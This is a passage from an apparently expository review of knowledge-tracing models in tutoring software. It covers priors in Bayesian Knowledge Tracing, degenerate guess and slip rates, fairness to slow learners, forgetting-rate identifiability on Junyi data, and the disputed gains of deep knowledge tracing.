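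They expressed their expectations as Dirichlet priors, which work like imaginary observations added to the real ones. For initial knowledge they added nine cases of a child knowing a word and six of a child not knowing it, which gives an average of 0.6. Adding 90 and 60 would have given the same average but implied that they were much more confident in it. The other priors were 2 and 9 for learning, 19 and 9 for guessing, and 1 and 15 for slipping. The guessing prior averages 0.68, again because of the recogniser.

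Suppose one could tell that ten children did not know a word and that the recogniser accepted three of their attempts. The data alone would give a guess rate of 0.3, but adding the prior would raise the estimate to (19 + 3) ÷ (28 + 10), or 0.58. With 1,000 such children and 300 accepted attempts, the estimate would be 0.31, because the prior has less influence as data accumulate.

The data came from 360 children, mostly between six and eight years old, who used the tutor for an average of 8.5 hours during the 2002–2003 school year. The children read about 1.95 million words in total, and Beck and Chang treated each of the 3,532 different words as a separate skill. They randomly split the children into two groups, one for fitting the parameters and one for testing them. For comparison, they fitted the same model without priors, starting the search from the average parameter values in an earlier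 experiment.

| | With priors | Without priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC on the children used for fitting | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| AUC on the other children | 0.620 | 0.614 |
| Exposures to master "bought" | 24 | 302 |
| Exposures to master "Rome" | 16 | 5,306 |
| Exposures to master "twist" | 15 | 22,313 |
| Average P(T) over all words | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Words with P(T) of 0.002 or less | 0 | 918 |

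The priors improved AUC by 0.006, with a margin of 0.002 on each figure, so the two models are almost interchangeable by that measure. But a tutor that used the model without priors to decide when a child had mastered "twist" would have an expected wait of more than 20,000 readings. About a quarter of all words had learning rates as low as those of the three words. Comparing average learning rates would not reveal this problem, because the average was the same in both models.

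An example with numbers close to the averages of the priors shows how the predictions can be so similar. If P(L0) is 0.6, P(G) is 0.68 and P(S) is 0.06, the recogniser should accept a word on the fourth reading 86% of the time with a learning rate of 0.1, and 84% of the time with a learning rate of 0.002. Yet at the higher rate 95% of children will know the word after 20 readings, while at the lower rate it takes more than 1,000 readings to reach 95%. The average child in the study read about 5,400 words, many of them common ones like "the", so a child probably met most of the rarer words only a few times, too few for slow and fast learning to produce very different predictions.

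Beck and Chang attributed the strange values to non-identifiability and thought that even ten times as much data would not help. The later results rule out that explanation. Beck and Chang's software fitted the children's sequences rather than the average curve, so more data of the right kind should in principle have helped. Short sequences and a noisy speech recogniser are more likely causes. The search may also have stopped at a poor solution, or the children may not have learned the way BKT assumes.

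The estimates of 15 to 24 exposures are believable, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because the priors were designed to produce believable values. Without any data, the priors' averages imply mastery after 11 exposures. Beck and Chang therefore checked the estimates against word frequency, which comes from outside the tutor. Children should start out knowing more of the words that are common in English text, so P(L0) should rise with a word's frequency. Frequency explained 16% of the variation in P(L0) for the model with priors and 1% for the model without them. Neither model had used word frequencies, and the priors were the same for every word, so this is better evidence that the estimates with priors were closer to what the children knew. Frequency still left most of the variation unexplained.

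### Showing how uncertain the parameters are

StanBKT, software that Pradhan and colleagues published in 2026, uses full Bayesian fitting to provide the margins of error that most BKT software leaves out. The user sets a prior for each parameter, and the program returns many sets of parameter values, with the more probable ones appearing more often. If students' answers barely distinguish heavy guessing from high initial knowledge, the returned sets should include examples of both. The user can then calculate a decision, such as when to stop practice, under each set and see whether it changes.

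In their worked example, Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 students doing 30 problems on one skill and randomly deleted a fifth of the answers. They used a version of BKT that also allows forgetting.

| Parameter | True value | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial knowledge | 0.40 | 0.452 | 0.055 |
| Learning | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Forgetting | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
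| Guessing | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| Slipping | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.006 |

All five estimates are roughly right, although those for forgetting and slipping are more than two standard deviations from the true values. The estimate of initial knowledge is about as precise as it could be, because the standard deviation would be 0.05 even if we could see directly which of the 100 students knew the skill. But this is an easy case. There are about 24 answers per student, more than twice the average in the Taiwanese data that Meng and colleagues used. There is also so little guessing and slipping that an answer nearly reveals whether the student knows the skill. Finally, the simulated students learned exactly as the model assumes.

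Full Bayesian fitting is slow, often by orders of magnitude, so StanBKT also offers faster approximations. Pradhan and colleagues warn that one of them, variational inference, can understate the uncertainty and simplify the dependencies between parameters. This is a serious drawback here, because users most need to see the dependency between initial knowledge and guessing.

Pradhan and colleagues cap the guess and slip rates at 0.5 as well as using priors, because priors alone may not keep the fit away from unrealistic values. That limit is reasonable for most tutors, but it would have excluded the Reading Tutor's guess rate of 0.53, which was high because the recogniser accepted so many misread words.

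## When fitted guess and slip rates contradict their names

The Reading Tutor's high guess rate at least reflected real errors by its speech recogniser. But fitting can produce guess and slip rates that make no sense as rates of guessing and slipping, a problem Doroudi and Brunskill described as semantic degeneracy. A tutor that uses such values may lower its estimate of a student's knowledge because she answered correctly, or move students on while they still get half their exercises wrong.

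### When a right answer lowers the estimate

Suppose fitting gives a guess rate of 0.6 and a slip rate of 0.5. Under these values, students who don't know the skill answer correctly 60% of the time, and students who know it do so only 50% of the time. If the tutor's estimate is 0.5, a right answer changes it to:

0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45

A wrong answer changes the estimate to 0.56. Adding a learning step with P(T) = 0.1 makes the reversal harder to notice because both answers then raise the estimate, to 0.51 after a right answer and 0.60 after a wrong one.

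A right answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by (1 − P(S)) ÷ P(G). This ratio is below 1 whenever P(G) and P(S) add up to more than 1.

Gweon and colleagues found such values when they fitted BKT to seven sets of scores from a physics game, in which students adjusted a ramp so that a car would land in a given place. They put no limits on the parameters, and in three sets the average guess and slip rates added up to more than 1. In one set the guess rate was 0.84 and the slip rate 0.39. In all three, the students' scores fell as they went on. Because standard BKT has no forgetting, it can fit falling scores only if students who know the skill do worse than students who don't.

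Even when the guess and slip rates sum to less than 1, a wrong answer can raise the estimate that a student knows the skill. Suppose the guess, slip and learning rates are all 0.4, and the estimate is 0.5. A wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.40, but the learning step then raises it to 0.64. The estimate rises again with each further error, and thirteen wrong answers in a row would bring it past the mastery threshold of 0.95.

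To find out when this happens, van de Sande looked for fixed points, which are estimates that an update leaves unchanged. For wrong answers, the relevant fixed point is:

P(T) × (1 − P(G)) ÷ (1 − P(G) − P(S))

When the estimate is above this value, an error lowers it. When the estimate is below it, an error raises it, because the learning step adds more than the error takes away. With the values from the example of Ana and Ben, the fixed point is 0.11, so no number of errors could push Ben's estimate below 0.11. With all three rates at 0.4, the formula gives 1.2. No estimate can be that high, so every error raises the estimate. Requiring the fixed point to be below 1 gives van de Sande's limit on the learning rate:

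P(T) < 1 − P(S) ÷ (1 − P(G))

If the guess and slip rates are both 0.4, the learning rate must be below 1/3. The limit also rules out the first kind of reversal, because it is negative when the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, and a learning rate can't be negative.

### Students who improve gradually

If students learn in a way that BKT does not model, the fitting software can often improve the fit by adjusting the guess or slip rate to compensate. Doroudi and Brunskill showed this in 2017 by fitting BKT to answers they generated from other models of learning.

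A later simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, shows what this does to a tutor's decisions. They generated answers from the additive factor model, in which skill grows a little with each exercise. It has no hidden state of knowing or not knowing. The probability of a right answer at exercise i is:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β + γi))

Here θ is the student's ability, β is the difficulty of the skill, and γ is the learning rate. The simulation had only one skill, so Doroudi and Brunskill set β to zero. Abilities varied around an average of −2, and γ was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. A slow learner of average ability therefore has a 12% chance of getting the first exercise right and a 27% chance on the twentieth, and needs about 99 exercises to reach 95%. A fast learner of average ability starts at 13%, reaches 50% on the twentieth exercise,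 and needs about 50 exercises to reach 95%.

Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to 20 answers from each of 200 such students, about half of them slow learners and half fast. The fitted slip rate was 0.41. Separate fits gave 0.45 for slow learners and 0.44 for fast learners. BKT has only two levels of accuracy, one for students who know the skill and one for those who don't. Few of these students came close to 95% accuracy within 20 exercises, so the best-fitting upper level was only 55% to 59%, and the slip rate was the remaining 41% to 45%.

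They then let several rules decide when to stop practice for 500 new students of each kind, and recorded how likely the students were to get the next exercise right at that point:

| Stopping rule | Slow learners' accuracy | Fast learners' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BKT fitted to both groups together | 49% | 60% |
| BKT fitted to each group separately | 45% | 56% |
| Three right answers in a row | 47% | 58% |
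| Five right answers in a row | 67% | 76% |
| Additive factor model, stopping at 95% | 95.5% | 96.2% |

With the values from the joint fit, a right answer multiplies the odds of knowing the skill by 3.9, while a wrong one divides them by only 2.1. A student who alternated between right and wrong answers, starting with a right one, would reach mastery at the thirteenth exercise.

Checking the model's predictions would give little warning of this. At an estimate of 0.95, the jointly fitted model predicts a right answer with probability 57%, which is not far from the actual 49% and 60%. The error is in the meaning of "knows the skill", which a designer could notice only by asking whether students who know a skill would really answer wrongly 41% of the time.

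Separate fits left the gap between slow and fast learners at 11 percentage points. This may help explain an old result from the Lisp tutor, where weaker students still tended to score lower after Corbett and Anderson adjusted the parameters for each student. Doroudi and Brunskill point out that a model of the wrong form could produce this pattern.

The additive factor model did well partly because it had generated the data, but it had no advance knowledge of individual students. The program re-estimated each student's ability and learning rate after every answer, and stopped only when the estimated accuracy had been at least 95% for three exercises in a row. The simulation cannot show how real students learn, although ACT, like the model, treats learning as gradual.

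### Fast and slow learners in one model

BKT can also treat slow learners worse than fast ones even when students learn exactly as it assumes. In a companion simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill, all students started with no knowledge of the skill and had guess and slip rates of 0.2. Slow learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and needed 20 exercises on average to learn the skill, while fast learners had a rate of 0.3 and needed about three. A single BKT model fitted to a mixture of the two groups estimated the guess rate at 0.21 and the slip rate at 0.20, both almost exactly right, but its learning rate of 0.10 was too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

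The next table shows what happened to 5,000 students of each kind. "Extra exercises" are the ones students did after they had learned the skill.

| Stopping rule | Slow learners passed without learning | Fast learners passed without learning | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BKT fitted to both groups together | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT with each group's true values | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
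| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Additive factor model, stopping at 80% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

With the joint model, about 3% of all students passed without having learned the skill. That is within the 5% allowed by a threshold of 0.95, but almost all of these students were slow learners. Doroudi and Brunskill warn that such gaps could grow as later material builds on earlier skills. If a course had ten skills and the errors were independent, 43% of slow learners would pass at least one skill without learning it, compared with 3% of fast learners.

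Even so, BKT was much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. Achieving the same gap between the groups with a fixed number of exercises would have required about 46 extra exercises per student.

Some learning platforms skip the model and stop practice after a set number of right answers in a row. With a guess rate of 0.2, a student who doesn't know the skill has only a 0.8% chance of getting any particular three exercises right. But slow learners do about 20 exercises before they learn the skill, so they have many more chances to guess three in a row. Requiring five in a row nearly eliminated these premature stops but about doubled the extra practice. When students improved gradually, however, the same rule still stopped practice at an accuracy of 67% for slow learners and 76% for fast ones.

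Real data from Khan Academy, a free online learning platform, show a similar pattern after a longer run of correct answers. According to Doroudi and Brunskill, students who needed more problems to get ten right in a row were more likely to miss the next one than students who got their first ten right.

A counting rule also makes assumptions about how students learn, although it has no parameters to fit. *Mastery Learning Heuristics and Their Hidden Models* (Doroudi, 2020) shows that such rules can be reinterpreted as model-based methods. For example, if the slip rate in BKT is zero, any error proves that the student didn't know the skill. The estimate then drops to P(T) after every error, and the student always needs the same number of right answers in a row to reach mastery from there.

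### Limits on the fitted values

The most common remedy is to cap the guess and slip rates during fitting. Slater and Baker list three versions in *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*. Corbett and Anderson allowed guess rates up to 0.30 and slip rates up to 0.10. Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed in 2008 that neither rate should exceed 0.5. The third version requires only that the two rates add up to no more than 1. The gradual learners' slip rates of 0.41 to 0.45 exceed the first slip limit but satisfy the other two versions, so the looser caps would not have changed the decisions in that simulation.

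The tightest cap would have changed the outcome for the student who alternates between right and wrong answers. With the guess rate at 0.3, the slip rate at 0.1 and the other two parameters unchanged, an error divides the odds that she knows the skill by 7, and the estimated probability that she knows it never rises above 0.2. She would keep practising, which is surely better than passing her.

This improvement comes from the designer's judgement, not from the data. By capping slip at 0.1, the designer decides that a student who gets a skill right less than 90% of the time doesn't know it. That may be a sensible standard for mastery, but the model still assumes that students learn all at once, and the capped values fit the records less well. A cap can also exclude a correct value, as it could have in the Reading Tutor.

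In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024) derive their limits from two requirements, that a right answer must never lower the estimate and that a wrong answer must never raise it, even after the learning step. The first requirement means that P(G) and P(S) must not add up to more than 1. The second means that the estimate must always be above van de Sande's fixed point for wrong answers. They prove that if P(L0) is above the fixed point, every later estimate is too.

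Shchepakin and colleagues tested these limits on 100 artificial datasets, each with 300 students answering ten questions. They generated the answers with BKT, so the model had the right form. The usual fitting method, starting from random values, still gave parameters that were far from the true values and broke at least one limit in 20 of the 100 cases. When they refitted a dataset that had given good results 100 times from different starting values, 20 of those fits failed as well. The search had evidently stopped at a poor solution. A new fitting method that enforced the limits got close to the true values every time.

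These limits solve the problem when the search has failed, but not when the model is misspecified. The joint fit to the gradual learners satisfies all of them, with a fixed point of 0.04 and an initial estimate of 0.065, yet it passes slow learners when they are right only 49% of the time.

The limits can also rule out correct parameters. The fast learners in the companion simulation started with no knowledge, which is below the fixed point of 0.4 for their true values. If one of them gets the first exercise wrong, BKT raises the estimate from 0 to 0.3. This is reasonable because BKT assumes that a student can learn from an exercise she got wrong. Requiring that errors never raise the estimate conflicts with this assumption whenever a skill is new to nearly everyone.

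Gweon and colleagues object to setting limits by hand because an unrestricted fit can reveal that something is wrong. Shchepakin and colleagues would enforce the limits, but they also find violations useful. For instance, if students who know a skill seem to do worse than those who don't, the wording of a question may be leading the students who know the skill to overthink it. Slater and Baker associate high guess and slip rates mostly with badly defined skills, questions of very uneven difficulty, and very careless students. A designer can address the first two, but may never look for them if the software reports only a capped value.

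Fitting without caps can also produce alarming values by chance when the class is small. In simulations where students learned as BKT assumes and the true guess rate was 0.25, Slater and Baker found that estimates of that rate had a standard deviation of 0.12 with 25 students and 0.04 with 500. It makes sense to fit without caps first, using several starting points and enough students. If the strange values persist, the skill definitions and questions need checking, and a cap would only hide the problem.

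### Estimating each guess and slip from its context

Baker, Corbett and Aleven also tried a more ambitious remedy in 2008. Instead of giving each skill one guess rate and one slip rate, they estimated for each answer how likely it was to be a guess or a slip. *Knowledge Inference*, a lecture on extensions to BKT, describes the procedure:

1. Fit an ordinary BKT model.
2. Go back through the records and use each student's next two answers to calculate the probability that an answer was a guess or a slip. A right answer followed by two wrong ones, for example, was more likely to be a guess.
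3. Train a regression to predict these probabilities from what the tutor can observe at the time, such as how quickly the student answered.
4. Use the regression's predictions in place of the fixed rates in the BKT update.

This allows for a careless error by a student who has just got several similar steps right. But the training labels in the second step come from an ordinary BKT model, so if that model misclassifies partial knowledge as slipping, the regression will learn to do the same.

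The method predicted students' answers much better than ordinary BKT in Cognitive Tutors for middle-school mathematics, algebra and geometry. It did much worse in a genetics tutor and in ASSISTments. According to the lecture, its overall effect on prediction was "very inconsistent".

The genetics result comes from *Ensembling Predictions of Student Knowledge within Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Baker, Pardos and colleagues, 2011), which compared nine student models on the records of 76 university students, who had taken 23,706 actions in the tutor. On a measure equivalent to the AUC, averaged over students, ordinary BKT scored 0.70. The contextual version scored 0.49, slightly worse than chance and the lowest of the nine. Predicting from each student's past share of right answers scored 0.57. Replacing the fixed rates with more detailed ones therefore does not reliably improve prediction,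 let alone the estimate of knowledge.

Contextual slip estimates also helped predict outcomes outside the tutor. Baker and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance*, found that slipping in the tutor predicted scores on a later paper test, even after they controlled for BKT's estimate of knowledge. According to the lecture, students with higher average slip estimates were also less likely to attend college several years later, again after controlling for knowledge.

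Slips predict so much that they are hard to explain as only random accidents by students who knew the skill. The lecture suggests that some students may be careless in general, or may have shallow knowledge that works on some problems and fails on others. If their knowledge is shallow, what the model counts as slips are partly signs of incomplete knowledge, as they were in the simulation with gradual learners.

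### Letting knowledge have degrees

Another remedy is to change the model's form. *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* (Pelánek, 2018) proposes a hidden Markov model in which students can have different degrees of knowledge. A logistic curve, like the one in the additive factor model, links each degree to the probability of a right answer. The tutor then needs one threshold for how much knowledge is enough and another for how certain it must be that the student has reached that level. A designer could, for example, require 95% certainty that the student would answer at least 90% of exercises correctly.

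In BKT, the usual threshold of 0.95 sets only how certain the tutor must be that a student knows the skill. The level of accuracy that counts as knowing it depends on the fitted slip rate. With the joint fit to the gradual learners, a tutor using this threshold would therefore be 95% certain that a student had reached a state in which students get 59% of their answers right.

Allowing for gradual learning can lead to unnecessary practice if students actually learn all at once. In the companion simulation, the additive factor model passed almost nobody too early, but it gave slow learners an average of 19.4 extra exercises, compared with 5.0 under the joint BKT model. This was partly because the additive factor model had to estimate two quantities from each student's own answers, while BKT took its parameters from the records of earlier students.

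## A forgetting rate that did not measure forgetting

Standard BKT assumes that students never forget, so later models often add a rate at which knowledge decays without practice. A tutor could use such rates to decide when to bring each topic back for review. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan fitted forgetting rates to the records of 25,000 students. Their own checks showed that the result, which had looked like a clear success, was not evidence of forgetting.

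### A model in which knowledge decays

In their model, a student's knowledge of a topic is a number k between 0 and 1. Practice pushes it up, and forgetting pulls it down all the time. For a single topic the equation is:

rate of change of k = a × (1 − k) − λ × k

Here a is the effect of practice at that moment and λ is the topic's forgetting rate. Practice has less effect as k approaches 1. Increasing the intensity of practice, p, has diminishing returns, because a = A × (1 − e^(−αp)), where A is the largest possible effect and α determines how quickly a approaches A as p increases. Practising one topic can also improve another, so the model has a value of A for every pair of topics. A logistic curve converts k into the probability of a right answer, with a separate difficulty setting for each topic.

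Ordinary sequences of answers can identify BKT, but this model needs particular kinds of practice. For two topics, Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that one can recover all eight parameters if the schedule contains the following:

- **Rest.** While the student practises neither topic, only forgetting acts. If k falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in ten days, λ is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) ÷ 10, or about 0.029 per day.
- **Isolated practice of each topic.** If the student practises only fractions and her knowledge of decimals changes by more than forgetting explains, the rest must come from transfer.
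- **Varied intensity during isolated practice.** At a single intensity, a topic that responds weakly to heavy practice looks the same as one that responds strongly to light practice. Doubling the intensity multiplies a by 1 + e^(−αp), so the size of the increase gives α.

Engineers call this excitation, meaning variation in a system's inputs rich enough to reveal the quantities they want to estimate. *Examining the impact of forcing function inputs on structural identifiability* (2024) proves that, for a large class of differential equations, adding a known input never makes identifiability worse. The proof assumes perfect data and does not extend to practical identifiability.

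The theorem for two topics also assumes that we can observe k itself, continuously and without error. Under those conditions, Kostanian and Beklaryan recovered the parameters of simulated students to about fifteen digits. When they added errors of 0.01 to k, the estimates were off by 18%. With errors of 0.05, they were off by about 34 times the true values. A tutor has only right and wrong answers, which are much noisier than that.

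### The correlation and the checks

The real records came from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, and covered 39 topics. The main analysis measured time by the number of answers, so λ was a rate per answer, not per day. The fitted rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty, and this figure was nearly the same across five training runs. Controlling for the number of answers on each topic lowered the correlation only to 0.78.

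"Difficulty" here was the share of wrong answers in the same records, so its correlation with the forgetting rate was not an outside check like Beck and Chang's use of word frequencies. According to Kostanian and Beklaryan, papers on interpretable knowledge tracing often rely on correlations like this one, and it is easy to believe that students forget hard topics faster.

The next table shows how the correlation held up when Kostanian and Beklaryan changed the data or the model.

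| Fitted quantity | Data | Correlation with difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting rate | Real answers | 0.83 |
| Forgetting rate | Real answers in shuffled order | 0.83 |
| BKT slip rate | Real answers | 0.80 |
| Forgetting rate | Simulated answers, same true rate for every topic | 0.72 |
| Forgetting rate | Simulated answers, true rates unrelated to difficulty | 0.69 |

The shuffle put each student's answers in random order, which kept the number of right and wrong answers on each topic but removed their original sequence. Forgetting happens over time, so a correlation that depended on it should have largely disappeared.

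The comparison with BKT is a simple-baseline control. If a model without forgetting has a parameter that correlates with difficulty almost as strongly, the correlation can't be evidence that the new model's parameter measures forgetting. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend both controls for any claim that a parameter is interpretable, and both take little effort.

They also replaced the count of answers with real elapsed time, and compared the fitted rates with how steeply accuracy on each topic fell as the gap since earlier practice grew, which is a more direct measure of forgetting. The two correlated moderately (0.49), but the correlation was about the same without the real times (0.50).

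Next they gave all 39 topics one shared forgetting rate. The AUC on new students was 0.6553, the same as with separate rates, so the separate rates were unnecessary for prediction. Each topic's separate rate had come out almost the same in every training run, but that consistency is not evidence that the rates measured forgetting.

The simulated answers provide the strongest evidence. Kostanian and Beklaryan kept each student's real practice schedule but generated new answers from their own model, with a forgetting rate of 0.05 for every topic and the same error rates as in the real data. The fitted rates should all have been 0.05, but they ranged from 0.030 to 0.085, almost exactly the range in the real data, and were higher for harder topics. A mismatch between the model and the data can't explain this, because the same model generated the answers. When the true rates varied between topics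 but were unrelated to difficulty, the fitted rates correlated only 0.18 with the true ones.

The links between topics were not much better. They matched an expert's map of prerequisites with an AUC of only 0.57.

Other recent models have done poorly on similar controls. *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (Kadir, 2026) tested a version of BKT in which the next estimate also depends on the last ten changes in the student's estimated knowledge. This memory should help most after a long break. But on a dataset of 676,848 answers from ASSISTments, removing it raised the AUC for answers after gaps of at least 14 days from 0.567 to 0.576. Kadir concludes that naming a parameter does not establish what it means.

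Controls for order are also useful outside tutoring. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) compares models that use the order in which people consulted sources online with models that ignore or scramble it. None of the differences in how well the models predicted reasoning skills was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How a forgetting rate absorbs difficulty

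When a student practises steadily, learning and forgetting eventually balance, and her knowledge settles at:

k = a ÷ (a + λ)

If a is 0.2, a forgetting rate λ of 0.05 gives a level of 0.8, and a rate of 0.2 gives 0.5. The forgetting rate therefore changes the predicted share of right answers even if no student takes a break. If students make many errors on a topic, the software can fit those errors by raising λ.

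It could also fit them by raising the topic's difficulty setting. In a companion analysis, Kostanian and Beklaryan find that the two explanations can't be told apart from answers given under steady practice. How much of the difficulty ends up in each parameter then depends on where the search starts and on any penalties the designer has added. In the Junyi fit, the difficulty setting had a correlation of 0.945 with the error rate. It already accounted for most of the variation in that rate, which is why a single forgetting rate predicted just as well.

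*MemoryKT* (2025) mixes forgetting and question difficulty more explicitly. It gives each student a forgetting score, which rises more after a right answer if the question was hard. A correlation between that score and the difficulty of a student's questions would show only that the formula works as written.

The Junyi records do show signs of real forgetting. Students answered 75% of questions correctly after gaps of less than an hour, and 59% after gaps of more than thirty days. This comparison allows for differences between topics, though students who stay away for a month may also differ from those who don't. But only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more, and about 97% came within an hour. The overall fit therefore depends very little on whether the forgetting rate suits the long gaps, and much more on whether it helps match the success rate within a session, which affects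 nearly every answer.

Another million students using the site in the same way would mostly add more answers from within a session. Their data also couldn't separate α from A, because the analysis treated every exercise as practice of the same intensity, and separating them requires more than one intensity. The theorem gives conditions under which recovery works, and the Junyi records didn't meet them. Kostanian and Beklaryan note that this doesn't prove the fit had to fail.

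### Whether the controls can detect real forgetting

Kostanian and Beklaryan also needed to check that their control would accept a result when the forgetting was real, because a control that rejects every result is useless. They simulated 5,000 students on a designed schedule, with isolated practice at two intensities and a test at the start, middle and end of each rest.

At first, the fitted rates had almost no relation to the true ones, whether the answers were in order (0.11) or shuffled (0.10). With the planned values, forgetting barely affected the answers. A model given the true rates lost only 0.0005 of AUC when those rates were swapped between topics. When forgetting has so little effect, the controls can't distinguish a good method from a bad one.

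They then chose values that made forgetting easier to see. After allowing for difficulty, the correlation between fitted and true rates was now 0.40 with the answers in order and 0.03 with the answers shuffled. Shuffling can therefore show when a real signal is lost, at least under conditions chosen for that purpose. In these simulations, a student's answers depended more strongly on her knowledge than they seemed to on Junyi.

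Recovery was also far from exact. The true rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, but the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073, so a tutor using them would review quickly forgotten topics much too late. A well-designed schedule thus made the rates partly recoverable from right and wrong answers, but not perfectly recoverable as in the theorem.

The fitted rates had a correlation of 0.98 with difficulty in the original order and 0.99 after the shuffle, although in the original order they did contain some information about forgetting. So the shuffle on Junyi shows that the correlation with difficulty is not evidence of forgetting, but it can't rule out that the rates contain a little information about forgetting. The simulations on the real schedule make that less likely, but they reproduced a correlation of about 0.7 rather than the full 0.83, and Kostanian and Beklaryan have no explanation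 for the difference.

### Designing what to observe

Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend that new data include real rest periods, practice whose intensity varies at least twofold, and tests of students who are neither complete beginners nor close to full knowledge. They have not yet tried this in a course.

*Designing Learning Intervention Studies* (Liu and Culpepper, 2025) works out a design for models closer to BKT, in which students move between a few hidden states and mastery is permanent. It also allows the questions to change between sessions, as they usually do in a course, which makes learning hard to measure. Suppose 55% of the students who lacked a skill in the first session get a new question right in the second. Half of those who lacked the skill may have learned it, or none may have and the new question may be easy to guess.

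Their solution is to give two sets of questions in the first session and repeat one set in the second. With a single skill, each set can be one question. The two answers from the first session and the answer to the repeated question in the second then serve as the three noisy tests in the argument for BKT. The first session shows how often students with and without the skill get the repeated question right. If those rates are 90% and 20%, and 55% of students get the question right in the second session, then half of the students have learned the skill, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

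The repeated question must be equally hard both times, so the calculation can go wrong if a student remembers the answer. A different question that requires the same reasoning can replace it. With several skills, the simplest version of the design also requires the repeated set to include, for each skill, a question that tests only that skill. Every possible combination of skills must also occur among the students, which is impossible if nobody can learn the second skill before the first. Liu and Culpepper think their results could extend to skills that must be learned in order. No known conditions guarantee identifiability if the questions change and students answer only one per session.

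They tested this kind of design on simulated data with three hidden states. As the number of people rose from 250 to 8,000, the typical error in the estimated probabilities of moving between states fell from about 0.08 to 0.02. But the simulated people could move back and forth between all three states, so the test did not cover permanent mastery.

### What deliberate testing costs the learner

Extra questions take time. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, in *Addressing the Testing Challenge with a Web-Based E-Assessment System*, report that American critics in the 2000s complained that every hour of testing was an hour lost from teaching. Planning programs can take this time into account. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, reproduced one that counts the time taken by each example and quiz question, and tries to minimise the total time until the student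 has learned a concept.

Tests can also help students learn. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis of 61 comparisons in which testing improved learning by half a standard deviation more than restudying did. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary teaching. In *Testing frequency and student achievement*, Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026) found positive but not always significant effects. Practice tests seemed to help less when the material was complex or when they were compared with a more active form of teaching.

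This benefit makes forgetting harder to measure. Testing seems to work partly by slowing forgetting, so a question in the middle of a rest period changes the rate it is meant to measure. Researchers could avoid this by testing different students after different gaps, but they would learn less about each student.

The rest periods themselves probably do no harm. Murray, Horner and Göbel (2025) found in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* that spreading mathematics practice over several sessions had a small to medium benefit over doing it all at once.

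Students may learn less from isolated practice, in which they do one kind of problem at a time, than from mixing several kinds. The What Works Clearinghouse reviewed a trial with 787 Florida students under the title *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020). Students who did mixed worksheets averaged 62 on a later test, while those who did the same problems grouped by type averaged 38.

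Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of Desirable Difficulties*, found a much smaller difference over a whole school year. They randomly assigned 62 Nigerian primary schools to mixed or grouped practice. Mixed practice raised scores on end-of-term tests by 0.28 standard deviations, but on a test of the whole year's material the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The theorem requires only some periods of isolated practice, so the harm to students may be small, but nobody has measured it for this kind of schedule.

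Another way to lose less teaching time to testing is to teach during the test. ASSISTments, which Feng and colleagues helped build, gave students state test questions and broke any question they got wrong into steps. It also recorded how many hints and attempts they needed. For 417 students, first answers explained 57% of the variation in state test scores. Adding the measures of help raised this to 66%, compared with 59% for two paper practice tests. The students spent about four hours on the program and two on the paper tests, but the four hours included tutoring.

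## Deep knowledge tracing: a disputed gain in prediction

BKT and the forgetting model each start from a theory of learning, and each parameter is named for something in that theory. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), Piech, Bassen and colleagues trained a neural network, without such a theory, to predict a student's next answer from all of her earlier ones. On a standard ASSISTments dataset, the network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for BKT. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of that gain was real. Part of it seems to have come from scoring the two models differently, and part from records in which the same answer appeared more than once.

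### How the network works

BKT treats each skill separately. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) takes in a student's whole history in order, one answer at a time. After each answer it updates a list of 200 numbers, called the hidden state. From this list it calculates the probability that the student would get each possible exercise right if it came next. In the simplest version the two steps are:

new h = tanh(W₁ × x + W₂ × old h + b₁)

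predictions = σ(W₃ × new h + b₂)

Here x encodes which exercise the student has just done and whether she got it right, and h is the hidden state. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. The function tanh squeezes its result into the range −1 to 1, and σ into the range 0 to 1. The network is called recurrent because the old hidden state feeds into the new one. Piech and colleagues also used a more elaborate type, the LSTM, whose units hold their values until the input clears them.

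For 50 skills, BKT has 200 parameters. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) puts the LSTM's count at roughly 250,000. The LSTM's input has 100 possible values, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer on each skill. Each of its 200 units has four sets of 301 weights: 100 for the input, 200 for the previous hidden state and one constant. That makes 240,800, and the prediction step adds 10,050.

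Training adjusts all these weights to make the students' recorded answers as probable as possible. This takes a lot of data, and Piech and colleagues acknowledged that the method suits an online platform better than a small classroom.
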